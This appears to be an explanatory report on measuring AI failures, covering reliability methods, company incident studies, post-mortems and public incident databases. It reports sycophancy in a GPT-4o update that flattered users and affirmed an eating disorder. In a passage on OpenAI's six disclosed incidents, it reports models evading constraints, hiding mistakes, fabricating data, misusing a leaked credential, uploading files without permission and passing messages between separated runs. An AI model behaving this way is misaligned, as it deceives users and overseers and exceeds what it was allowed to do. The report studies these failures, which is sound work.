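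People find this hard too. When two of the project's annotators, both graduate students in computer science, labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Models therefore score low partly because some runs have no obvious single cause, and even a model as good as a typical annotator would probably score far below 100%.

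Tests with planted errors give much better results than tests with natural failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to rank the steps of a run by how likely each was to have caused the failure. It found 90.9% of the errors that researchers had inserted, but only 27.1% when trained and tested on natural failures from another benchmark. Length explains some of the gap, since the runs with planted errors averaged about six steps and the natural ones about 27. The model also did worse on agent systems missing from its training data, where it found 49.0% of planted errors, slightly fewer than always blaming the last step would find.

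These tools may be more useful for making a shortlist. On a third benchmark, of shorter natural failures, the top three steps in Duan and colleagues' ranking included the faulty step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random picks. The language models may also have room to improve. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. The classifier for one of them, Qwen 7B, found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time.

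For now, an engineer at the phone company could treat the steps a model suggests as possible causes, and test each one by correcting it and rerunning the agent from there. Because agents vary from run to run, one successful rerun isn't enough. If the agent fails nine times in ten without the correction and succeeds nine times in ten with it, the engineer has good evidence that the step caused the failure.

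### Deciding what to repair first

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of the ways a system can fail, with the causes, effects, warning signs and controls for each. Engineers traditionally set priorities by scoring each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. The phone company's table might include these rows.

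| Failure mode | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an out-of-date price | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| Promises a refund but doesn't issue it | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Shows a customer someone else's bill | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |

Multiplying the scores puts old prices ahead of leaked bills, an order few managers would accept. The scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. The order can also depend on arbitrary choices. If the company redrew its frequency scale so that old prices scored 6 instead of 8, all three products would be 120.

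The product can also fall just because failures become easier to detect. Software that compares every promised refund with the payments database might cut the difficulty of detection for missing refunds from 4 to 1, and the product from 120 to 30. The company could then put those refunds right quickly, but the agent would make the mistake just as often.

Measured quantities avoid some of these problems. Pan and colleagues express the risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose the agent quotes 600 old prices a month at a cost of $5 each, misses 150 refunds at $40 each, and leaks two bills at $20,000 each. The monthly costs are $3,000, $6,000 and $40,000, which reverses the original order. The figure for leaks is the least certain. Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic, so an average from past cases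 may leave out the worst ones. The company might sensibly put all level 1 failures first, regardless of their calculated cost.

### Tracking repairs until they work

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) records each failure, its severity and cause, the repair, the software version that contains the repair, and the evidence that the repair worked. An entry stays open until it includes that evidence, so a company cannot close it just because an engineer has installed the fix.

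The company can use the 3/n bound to work out how many conversations staff need to read. Before the repair, missing refunds affected 150 in every 100,000 conversations. If staff read 2,000 random conversations after the repair and find no missing refunds, the repair probably helped. To show that the rate has fallen to a tenth of its old level, they would need to read 20,000 without finding one. The automatic check against the payments database is better than sampling because it covers every conversation.

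Changes in the overall failure rate are harder to confirm. If 2,000 conversations sampled before a set of repairs contain 30 failures and 2,000 sampled afterwards contain 18, the rate appears to have fallen by 40%. But a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if nothing had changed. Companies also tend to start repairs after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without them. Comparing several months before and after the repairs, with a similar mix of requests, reduces this problem.

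### Turning failures into regression tests

A regression test checks that a system still does something it used to do. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in bug reports and support queues. After fixing the missing refunds, the phone company could add a test in which a simulated customer asks for a $40 refund that the company owes. The agent passes if it verifies the customer's identity, the payments database shows the refund, and the customer receives a confirmation.

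The test set also needs customers who aren't owed a refund, because otherwise an agent that refunded everyone would pass. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, so it tested both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't.

Like public benchmarks, these tests can be faulty, so someone has to read the transcripts when a model fails one. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults and used a less restrictive scaffold.

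Anthropic says that regression tests should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, but this doesn't mean that the agent almost never fails. Like OpenAI's collection of past failures, the tests cover only known problems, in proportions that don't match real use. The company's engineers also kept changing the agent until it passed the tests. The phone company's agent could pass all 50 tests and still fail in 1.5% of real conversations.

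A failed regression test is more informative to the company. If the agent passed all 50 tests last week and consistently fails three of them today, the latest update has probably broken something.

### Modelling failures over time

The company also wants to know whether months of repairs are making the agent more reliable. Because the agent keeps running after each failure, the data are a series of repeated events, and the simplest recurrent-event model assumes that they arrive independently at a steady rate per conversation. A reliability-growth model lets that rate change as engineers make repairs. Pan and colleagues use a version that can be written as

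expected failures in month t = exposure in month t × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and e^β is the factor by which the rate changes each month. If e^β is 0.9, the failure rate falls by 10% a month, and the phone company's 1.5% would become about 0.8% after six months. Pan and colleagues applied the model to exits from self-driving mode in California, with miles as the exposure. Between late 2017 and late 2019, the rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, while Zoox's was flat.

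Failures often come in clusters. If the payments system goes down for an afternoon, the agent may break 60 refund promises in a few hours, which is closer to one event than to 60. If the variance of the monthly counts is φ times what independent events would produce, engineers multiply the model's standard errors by √φ. Pony AI's counts had three times the variance expected of independent events, so its margin of error became about 1.7 times as wide.

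This adjustment allows for clusters but doesn't explain them. Other models let one failure raise the chance of another:

rate of refund errors = baseline rate + extra rate after recent billing-lookup errors

Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception system in which a model of this kind fitted the data better than models that treated each module separately. For the phone company, a large second term would be a reason to repair the billing lookup before the refund tool.

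Growth models work best when engineers improve the same system step by step, for example by correcting an expired price. Replacing or retraining the model behind the agent may remove hundreds of old failures and create new ones at the same time. Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair, but want developers to record the version and compare failures before and after. They cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained an image classifier, whose accuracy could fall before it recovered.

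Suppose repairs bring the phone company's failure rate down from 1.5% to 0.8%, a new model raises it to 1.2%, and further repairs lower it to 0.9%. A single trend line through all the months would show slow, steady progress, without the jump caused by the new model. Giving each model its own starting rate would make the jump visible. But if the company changes models every three months, it has only three monthly figures to estimate each model's trend from.

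A new model can also change the grader's error rates. Suppose the new model writes longer replies, and the grader's false-positive rate rises from 50 to 65 per 100,000, which raises total flags from 80 to 95. If the company still used the old error rates, it would calculate that serious failures had increased from 37.5 to about 56 per 100,000, when they hadn't changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can reverse the comparison between them. The correction divides by the grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, so mistakes in the error rates have a larger effect when that difference is small. With one grader and one set of biology questions, the difference was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both scores with the error rates from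 one model's answers could then produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

Lee and colleagues argue that the correction remains valid when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that those rates may change when the model does. The phone company can therefore keep using its old error rates while the same agent handles a busier or more difficult month, but after a change of model its staff should label a new sample of conversations before comparing failure rates.

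## What internal incident records and post-mortems have shown

Companies rarely publish their analyses of their own failures, but a few have. Microsoft researchers have twice studied the company's incident tickets for AI services. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish the tasks its researchers give them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written post-mortems on periods when their chatbots got worse.

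### Microsoft's incident tickets from 2020 to 2024

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for business customers and builds AI features into its own cloud products. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the incident tickets from these services. Microsoft opens a ticket when an engineer, a customer or an automatic monitor reports a problem, such as an outage, slow responses or bad output.

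The researchers used two samples. The larger one contained every resolved AI incident from between June 2020 and February 2024, hundreds of thousands in all. They identified these by the service involved or by words such as "GPT" in the ticket's title. The smaller sample contained only high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation of the cause, and excluded false alarms. For comparison, the researchers collected the same number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services.

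In the larger sample, monitors missed far more of the AI incidents and raised more false alarms.

| | AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that people detected | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

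False alarms don't explain the difference in detection. With false alarms excluded, people still detected about 39% of the AI incidents and 14% of the others. Chen and colleagues point out that 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services. Monitoring what a model writes is also harder than monitoring whether a server responds. For example, one monitor in the study raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour, so it would not detect a fluent answer that was wrong.

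Failures that both people and monitors missed have no tickets, so monitors probably missed more than 39% of all failures.

In the smaller sample, 49.8% of the serious AI incidents involved slow or failing services, and 35.7% involved failures to set up a model or the computing resources it needed. The other 14.5% involved invalid outputs. Most of these were poor or irrelevant answers, and the rest were faults in content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests.

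The 14.5% is a share of serious tickets, not the share of answers that are wrong. An outage affects thousands of customers at once and sets off alarms. Wrong answers scattered across a million conversations may never produce a high-severity ticket, even if they are far more common. Incident tickets therefore probably understate bad answers compared with outages. The published figures also can't show what share of the invalid outputs people detected, because the detection figures come from the larger sample and the symptom figures come from the smaller one.

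The serious incidents mostly had causes familiar from other computing services. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' incorrect use for 14.1% and operators' mistakes for 12.7%. Some of these faults made the model's answers worse. For example, faulty graphics processors could make a model produce gibberish, which a benchmark run on working hardware would not have revealed.

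Engineers fixed code in only 7.6% of the serious incidents, although code bugs caused about three times as many. Under time pressure, they preferred quicker measures such as returning to an earlier version or blocking a customer who was overloading the service. About a fifth of the incidents ended without intervention. A closed ticket therefore often means the service is working again, but the underlying fault may remain.

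Company policy prevented Chen and colleagues from publishing the real number of incidents, so readers can't calculate margins of error or tell whether a category with 2.2% of the incidents contains two cases or 200. Monthly AI incidents rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which the researchers attribute to millions of new users. Readers can't tell whether the incident rate rose or fell, because it would have halved if use grew twentyfold over the same period but more than tripled if use only tripled.

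### Serious incidents in spring 2025

Ranganathan and colleagues, also at Microsoft, did publish counts. They studied a platform that runs language, vision and speech models for customers, and included all 156 incidents from April to June 2025 that the company had rated 2 or 2.5 for severity. The scale runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. An incident rated 2.5 was as serious as a 2, but engineers resolved it during business hours.

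The researchers traced 94 incidents (60%) to the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs it to answer requests. In most of these, requests timed out or the engine ran out of resources. Infrastructure caused 31 incidents (20%), model configuration 25 (16%) and operational problems, such as faulty alerts, six (4%). If the three months were typical and the incidents independent, the 60% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The figure also depends on the researchers' decision to label incidents with several causes by the cause that came first in the engineers' summary.

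About five of the 156 incidents (3%) appear under invalid outputs, compared with 14.5% in the earlier study. This doesn't show that bad outputs became rarer, because Ranganathan and colleagues sorted incidents by cause while Chen and colleagues sorted them by symptom. If a faulty processor garbled a model's answers, the incident would count as an infrastructure failure when sorted by cause and as an invalid output when sorted by symptom. In one of the 2025 cases, a heavily loaded system occasionally produced malformed speech output, which caused errors in other software.

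Automatic alerts detected 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before customers reported them, which leaves 26% that monitors missed. The earlier study's figure was 38%, but several differences between the studies could explain the gap even if monitoring had not improved:

- Ranganathan and colleagues included only serious incidents, while the detection figure from Chen and colleagues covers all severities.
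- The 2025 study covered one platform for running models. The earlier one also covered services for customizing models and products still in preview.
- Most of the 2025 incidents were easy for software to notice. In 74% of them, the server returned a standard error code, which a monitor can count.

To find out whether monitoring has improved, Microsoft would have to compare the same services at the same severity in both periods.

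In the 2025 study, engineers only watched the system in 75 incidents (48%), usually because the problem passed. In 44 (28%), they had to make an urgent change to the code or settings. A quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of May's took more than 49 hours.

The study contains one real failure rate, the share of one customer's requests that timed out. It fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March, after engineers changed how the platform handled long requests. Because this is a share of requests, a change in usage can't explain the fall. However, the researchers chose this customer as an illustration, and a comparison of two months can't rule out other causes. They say other customers saw similar improvements, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing the raw data.

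### An earlier study at Google

Google engineers had found a similar pattern before chatbots were common. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed a decade of outages in one of the company's largest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously processes data and trains models. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a system across many computers. In a conference talk, McGlohon (2021) listed typical causes from the study, including badly tested releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

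The studies at both companies suggest that many outages of AI services have ordinary causes. They are weaker evidence that models themselves seldom fail, because a model can give worse answers for weeks without causing an outage. In a later talk, Underwood (2021) warned that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public is often first to notice a problem.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish their tasks

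OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's own research agents completed tasks from staff without human help. Because these estimates start from the tasks assigned, they have a denominator, which incident tickets lack. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures by task length.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
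|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. An average would badly mislead a team that wanted an agent to write that code.

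The summary of Udinmwen's article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the 25% as a failure rate of 75%. But that 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports counted success in the same way, agents completed more than half of these tasks with or without help. Whether needing one correction counts as failure depends on whether the user planned to supervise the agent.

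The September report also describes how OpenAI judges success. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and the company excludes tasks whose outcome remains uncertain. These exclusions could greatly distort the measured success rate. If a fifth of tasks had unclear outcomes and agents completed 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier can also make mistakes, and it might count more failures as successes when a newer agent writes more convincing summaries.

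It's also unclear how much of the improvement since March came from better agents. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents did only monitoring and coding, and consistently succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the work, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could test this by calculating the October success rate with March's mix of tasks.

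The estimates cover agents working for OpenAI's own researchers, who know the tools well and can choose which jobs to hand over. Customers with different work could see much higher or lower success rates.

### What a single case can prove

One well-documented failure proves that a system can fail in that way, even if it had passed every test. A post-mortem can also establish the cause, ideally through an experiment in which engineers introduce the suspected fault and see the failure appear, then remove the fault and see the failure disappear.

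A single case can't show how common such failures are, but ticket studies help by comparing how often different causes lead to incidents. In the 2025 Microsoft study, for example, inference-engine failures caused almost four times as many serious incidents as model configuration did.

A company can also use its logs to work out how much usage a fault affected. Anthropic did this for one of three faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

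### Three faults that degraded Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

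The second problem began on August 25 with an incorrect setting. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors.

The third bug was in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely next words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. A workaround for a different problem had hidden it. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes left out the most likely next word, because parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could give different answers for which word that was. They added a workaround, and in late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed it. Removing the workaround exposed the bug in the shortcut.

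Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and manual spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result would not count mistakes that Claude corrected along the way.

Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose results vary even when nothing is wrong. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. If the tests ran on servers without the fault, they could not have detected it. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said that it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

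Users noticed problems from early August, but Anthropic found their first reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. The reports were also contradictory. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while most had none.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is compatible with the figure of 0.8% of requests. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. A company could therefore downplay the problem by quoting the share of requests, while a critic could make it look worse by quoting the share of users.

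Several things delayed the diagnosis. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the decline look random. Engineers didn't immediately connect a surge in complaints on August 29 with that day's change to the servers. The third fault was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

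Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it made it harder for engineers to find the failed exchanges and reproduce the faults. Internal records are therefore less complete in practice than they seem from outside, because investigators may not be able to freely read every conversation the company holds.

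Anthropic deployed a fix for the first fault on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. Its public status record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it was still adding to the list of affected models on September 12. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on September 17.

The evidence for the cause of the third fault is strongest in Claude Haiku 3.5, where Anthropic confirmed the effect. Engineers could not reproduce the effect in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic gives the share of requests that were misdirected but not how many of them received noticeably worse answers, and it gives no shares for the other two faults.

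### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Some of the examples users reported were alarming. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, describes how ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

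According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations generally looked fine before the release. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some expert testers felt that the behaviour of OpenAI's model was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and it hadn't asked the testers to look for it. The company put the model's good scores ahead of the testers' vague sense that something was wrong, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

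The A/B test had a more basic weakness than Anthropic's noisy benchmarks. People often enjoy flattery, so sycophancy can raise user approval of a model even as it makes the model worse. A larger test would have measured that approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Anthropic took weeks to recognise its faults, probably because they affected small and changing groups of users. OpenAI's failure came from one update with a known release date, so the company could compare the model's behaviour before and after it.

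OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about the failure. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model too agreeable. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but the account doesn't describe testing it by retraining the model without the new reward. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, could reproduce the fault behind their third problem in a short piece of code.

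OpenAI didn't publish how often the updated model gave sycophantic replies, so the episode doesn't provide a failure rate. It also shows a limitation of counting incidents, because an incident file could have recorded the update as a single ticket, just like a fault that affected one customer for an hour.

### Six incidents in OpenAI's models

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, along with a procedure and deadlines for future disclosures. Fried and Sabin (2026) list the incidents in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs.

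In one incident, a model in training wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore some of its constraints. In another, a model aimed to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A third model used a leaked credential without permission while looking for company earnings, then made up the figures it couldn't find. In two others, models uploaded files to public websites without permission. In the remaining incident, models passed messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

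These cases are strong evidence that internal records are valuable. The public wasn't using these models, so it was unlikely to notice the failures, and no public benchmark would have captured what happened during training. Without OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders would probably not have known about these failures in its models.

The news accounts contain less information about causes. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that the models had advanced faster than it expected. That explains why OpenAI failed to prevent or catch the incidents, but not why a particular model hid its mistakes.

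The number of incidents is almost no guide to how often such behaviour occurs. The earliest happened in October 2025, so a chart based on disclosure dates would show a false jump in September 2026. OpenAI also found 27 cases in which a model had added unauthorised instructions to its notes, but a rate can't be calculated without the total number of notes. The company's simulated coding sessions are more useful for estimating frequency, because OpenAI knows how many tasks it replayed.

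## What public incident databases and outage reports capture

An AI failure can become public through news reports, lawsuits, regulators' files and complaints from users who can't log in, even when the company discloses nothing. Incident databases and outage trackers collect these reports, but their number can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how often AI systems fail.

### How the databases collect cases

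The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Volunteers submit links, mostly to news articles, and editors check them and group those about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues report that by spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run keyword searches. If a few of the most active ones stopped, the number of new incidents could fall even if AI systems were failing as often as before.

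The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. It works with a rolling four-day window, so it may count a follow-up article published a week later as a second incident. It also picks up trend stories and general warnings. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

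A third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), works much like the AIID. The public submits incidents, mainly from general and trade news, and editors review them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses only the AIID but considers it representative of the core data in both databases.

Entries can represent very different amounts of harm. The AIID had 12 entries for 2025 that matched the self-harm search, and six of them described individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries, one of which summarised OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A count of entries would give that summary the same weight as an entry about one person's death.

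### Which failures get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to enter a database. The table shows what happens at each filter to two failures based on their examples.

| Filter | A driverless car kills a pedestrian | A credit model unfairly marks down some postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Witnesses see the crash | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
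| Attribution to AI | The car had no driver | Applicants may not know that software made the decision |
| Recording | Police and a regulator open files | The lender logs an ordinary refusal |
| Disclosure | The regulator and the press publish details | The lender has no reason to publish anything |
| Capture | Contributors see many articles | Contributors have no article to find |
| Scope | The death clearly counts as a harm | Editors would probably accept it, but nobody submits it |

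Public incident databases over-represent sudden and shocking events, as well as harms to people who speak English and can attract attention. They seldom include slow or widely spread harms. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach a court are less likely to be included than sudden events but more likely than slow or widely spread harms, because the lawsuit creates a public record.

Ordinary errors are also nearly absent from the AIID, because journalists seldom write about them. A company's chatbot could misquote phone bills thousands of times a month without any of those errors appearing in the database.

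Late reports also make recent months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report in the AIID. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

### News reports compared with mandatory collision reports

Abraham and colleagues tested how well the AIID tracks self-driving incidents by comparing its monthly counts with those from California's mandatory collision reports between January 2019 and February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in any month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. The paper gives the study period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74.

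The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news coverage might arrive late, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID counts lagging by two months. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then tried a less demanding comparison, borrowed from public health. Health agencies often place an epidemic in a phase, such as acceleration or decline, even when they can't count every case. The researchers used fixed rules to place each month in one of six phases, based on how its incident count compared with the average and whether counts had been rising over three months. For example, a rising count meant "rapid expansion", and a high count that had stopped rising meant "endemic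 and unmitigated". Months without incidents had their own phase.

The AIID and the California data matched on phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The kappa was 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Much of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the AIID had no incidents in 46 months and the researchers placed no month of the California data in the "no incidents" phase. In the other 39 months, agreement was somewhat better but still poor, with 13 matches compared with about eight expected by chance.

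The sources also differed on when the level of incidents shifted. A statistical test found five shifts in the California reports and three in the AIID, and only two of them coincided. In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving car struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its service. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and that number fell to nearly zero. The AIID, however, recorded slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the difference could be due to chance.

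A low correlation between the AIID's driving incidents and California's collision file doesn't show that the AIID describes its own cases badly, because the two sources count different events. The AIID's driving incidents include crashes outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars supervised by a human. They also include an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its software, and a 2017 case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. California's file covers collisions, many too minor for the news, by companies with permission to test there.

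Small numbers also weaken the correlation. Even if the AIID contained a random 7% of California's collisions, which averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine whether a given month had no entries, one or two. A better test would match individual events and calculate what share of California's collisions, minor and serious, reached the AIID.

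The objection doesn't make the AIID a reliable measure of risk. Someone using only the AIID to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous would have to rely on the same mixture of events. In California, they would have been wrong about most of the changes in the number of collisions.

The text of the entries was more useful than the count. Abraham and colleagues used their knowledge of the industry to interpret the reports. They set aside the Tesla cases and the small trials in other states, and identified Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. They had already seen the California data, so their reading is weaker evidence than a correct reading by experts who hadn't.

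### Incident indices for insurers

Insurers want something like road deaths per mile for AI, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to build it from public data. Its incident index averages four series, each scaled so that 2023 equals 1:

- incidents in the AIID that involve generative or other advanced AI
- OpenAI's figures on rule-breaking content and reports to child-protection authorities
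- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and similar reports
- lawsuits about such systems

A second index measures usage by combining the number of chatbot users, the number of messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models. By 2025 the incident index had risen 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents relative to use had fallen by about 80%.

The ratio fell by between 69% and 89% when the researchers left out any single series. When they tried leaving out every possible combination of one or two series, it fell in 44 of 45 cases. For incidents, the exception used only the two companies' figures, which are mostly missing for 2023.

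This check can't detect a bias common to the series. The insurance researchers suspect that public reporting captures a shrinking share of failures as AI becomes routine and its failures less newsworthy. If that share had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, it would explain the entire decline. A drop that large in two years seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the usage index may exaggerate growth, since newer models process far more text to answer the same question. The 80% decline is good evidence that use grew faster than reported incidents, but weak evidence of how much more reliable the systems became.

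Media attention can bias the index in the other direction. When Abraham and colleagues modelled deepfake incidents in the AIID, a one-standard-deviation rise in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more incidents, after they controlled for time and the availability of deepfake tools. The effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), but if it's real, a rise in publicity could be mistaken for a rise in harm.

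The companies' enforcement figures depend on how much they spend on detection. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so recorded violations per message fell by about an eighth. If OpenAI also went from catching 40% of violations to catching 60% in that year, the true rate of violations fell by about 42%. But a company could record the same one-eighth fall by cutting its detection budget, even if the true rate did not improve, and an insurer that set prices by these figures would reward it for looking less carefully.

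These figures also include events that aren't failures. If a company bans a user who asked for help with a crime, the ban adds to the incident index even if the model refused. Policy changes can also distort the figures. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up over 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year, and the insurance researchers excluded them.

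### What status pages show about outages

Outage rates are easier to calculate than rates of other failures. For a service that should always be available, researchers can divide the hours of disruption by the total hours in the period. But it is difficult to find out when the service was disrupted and for how many users.

Most of the evidence comes from status pages, where companies announce problems with their own services. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) examines eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. Its dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), draws on the companies' status pages, so it can't include outages they never announced. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically collects and analyzes such incidents.

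*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) combines status pages with post-mortems, archived web pages, news and forum posts in a registry that covers 30 providers of AI, cloud and developer services from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu reduced 8,189 reports to 5,868 separate incidents. The duplicates included 35 hourly notices that the Chinese company Moonshot posted about a single outage of its Kimi service.

The registry shows how much a comparison of two companies depends on the measure.

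| | All incidents | Disruptions for developers lasting 1 to 24 hours | Total length of these disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 727 | 303 | 838 hours |
| OpenAI | 650 | 175 | 887 hours |

Anthropic had 73% more of these disruptions, but OpenAI's lasted almost twice as long on average, so total disruption time was similar. If none of a company's disruptions overlapped, each company had a problem with some developer service for about 5% of the period. A disruption might affect only one model or a small share of requests, so customers weren't necessarily cut off for that long. In a notice on *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers' availability may differ.

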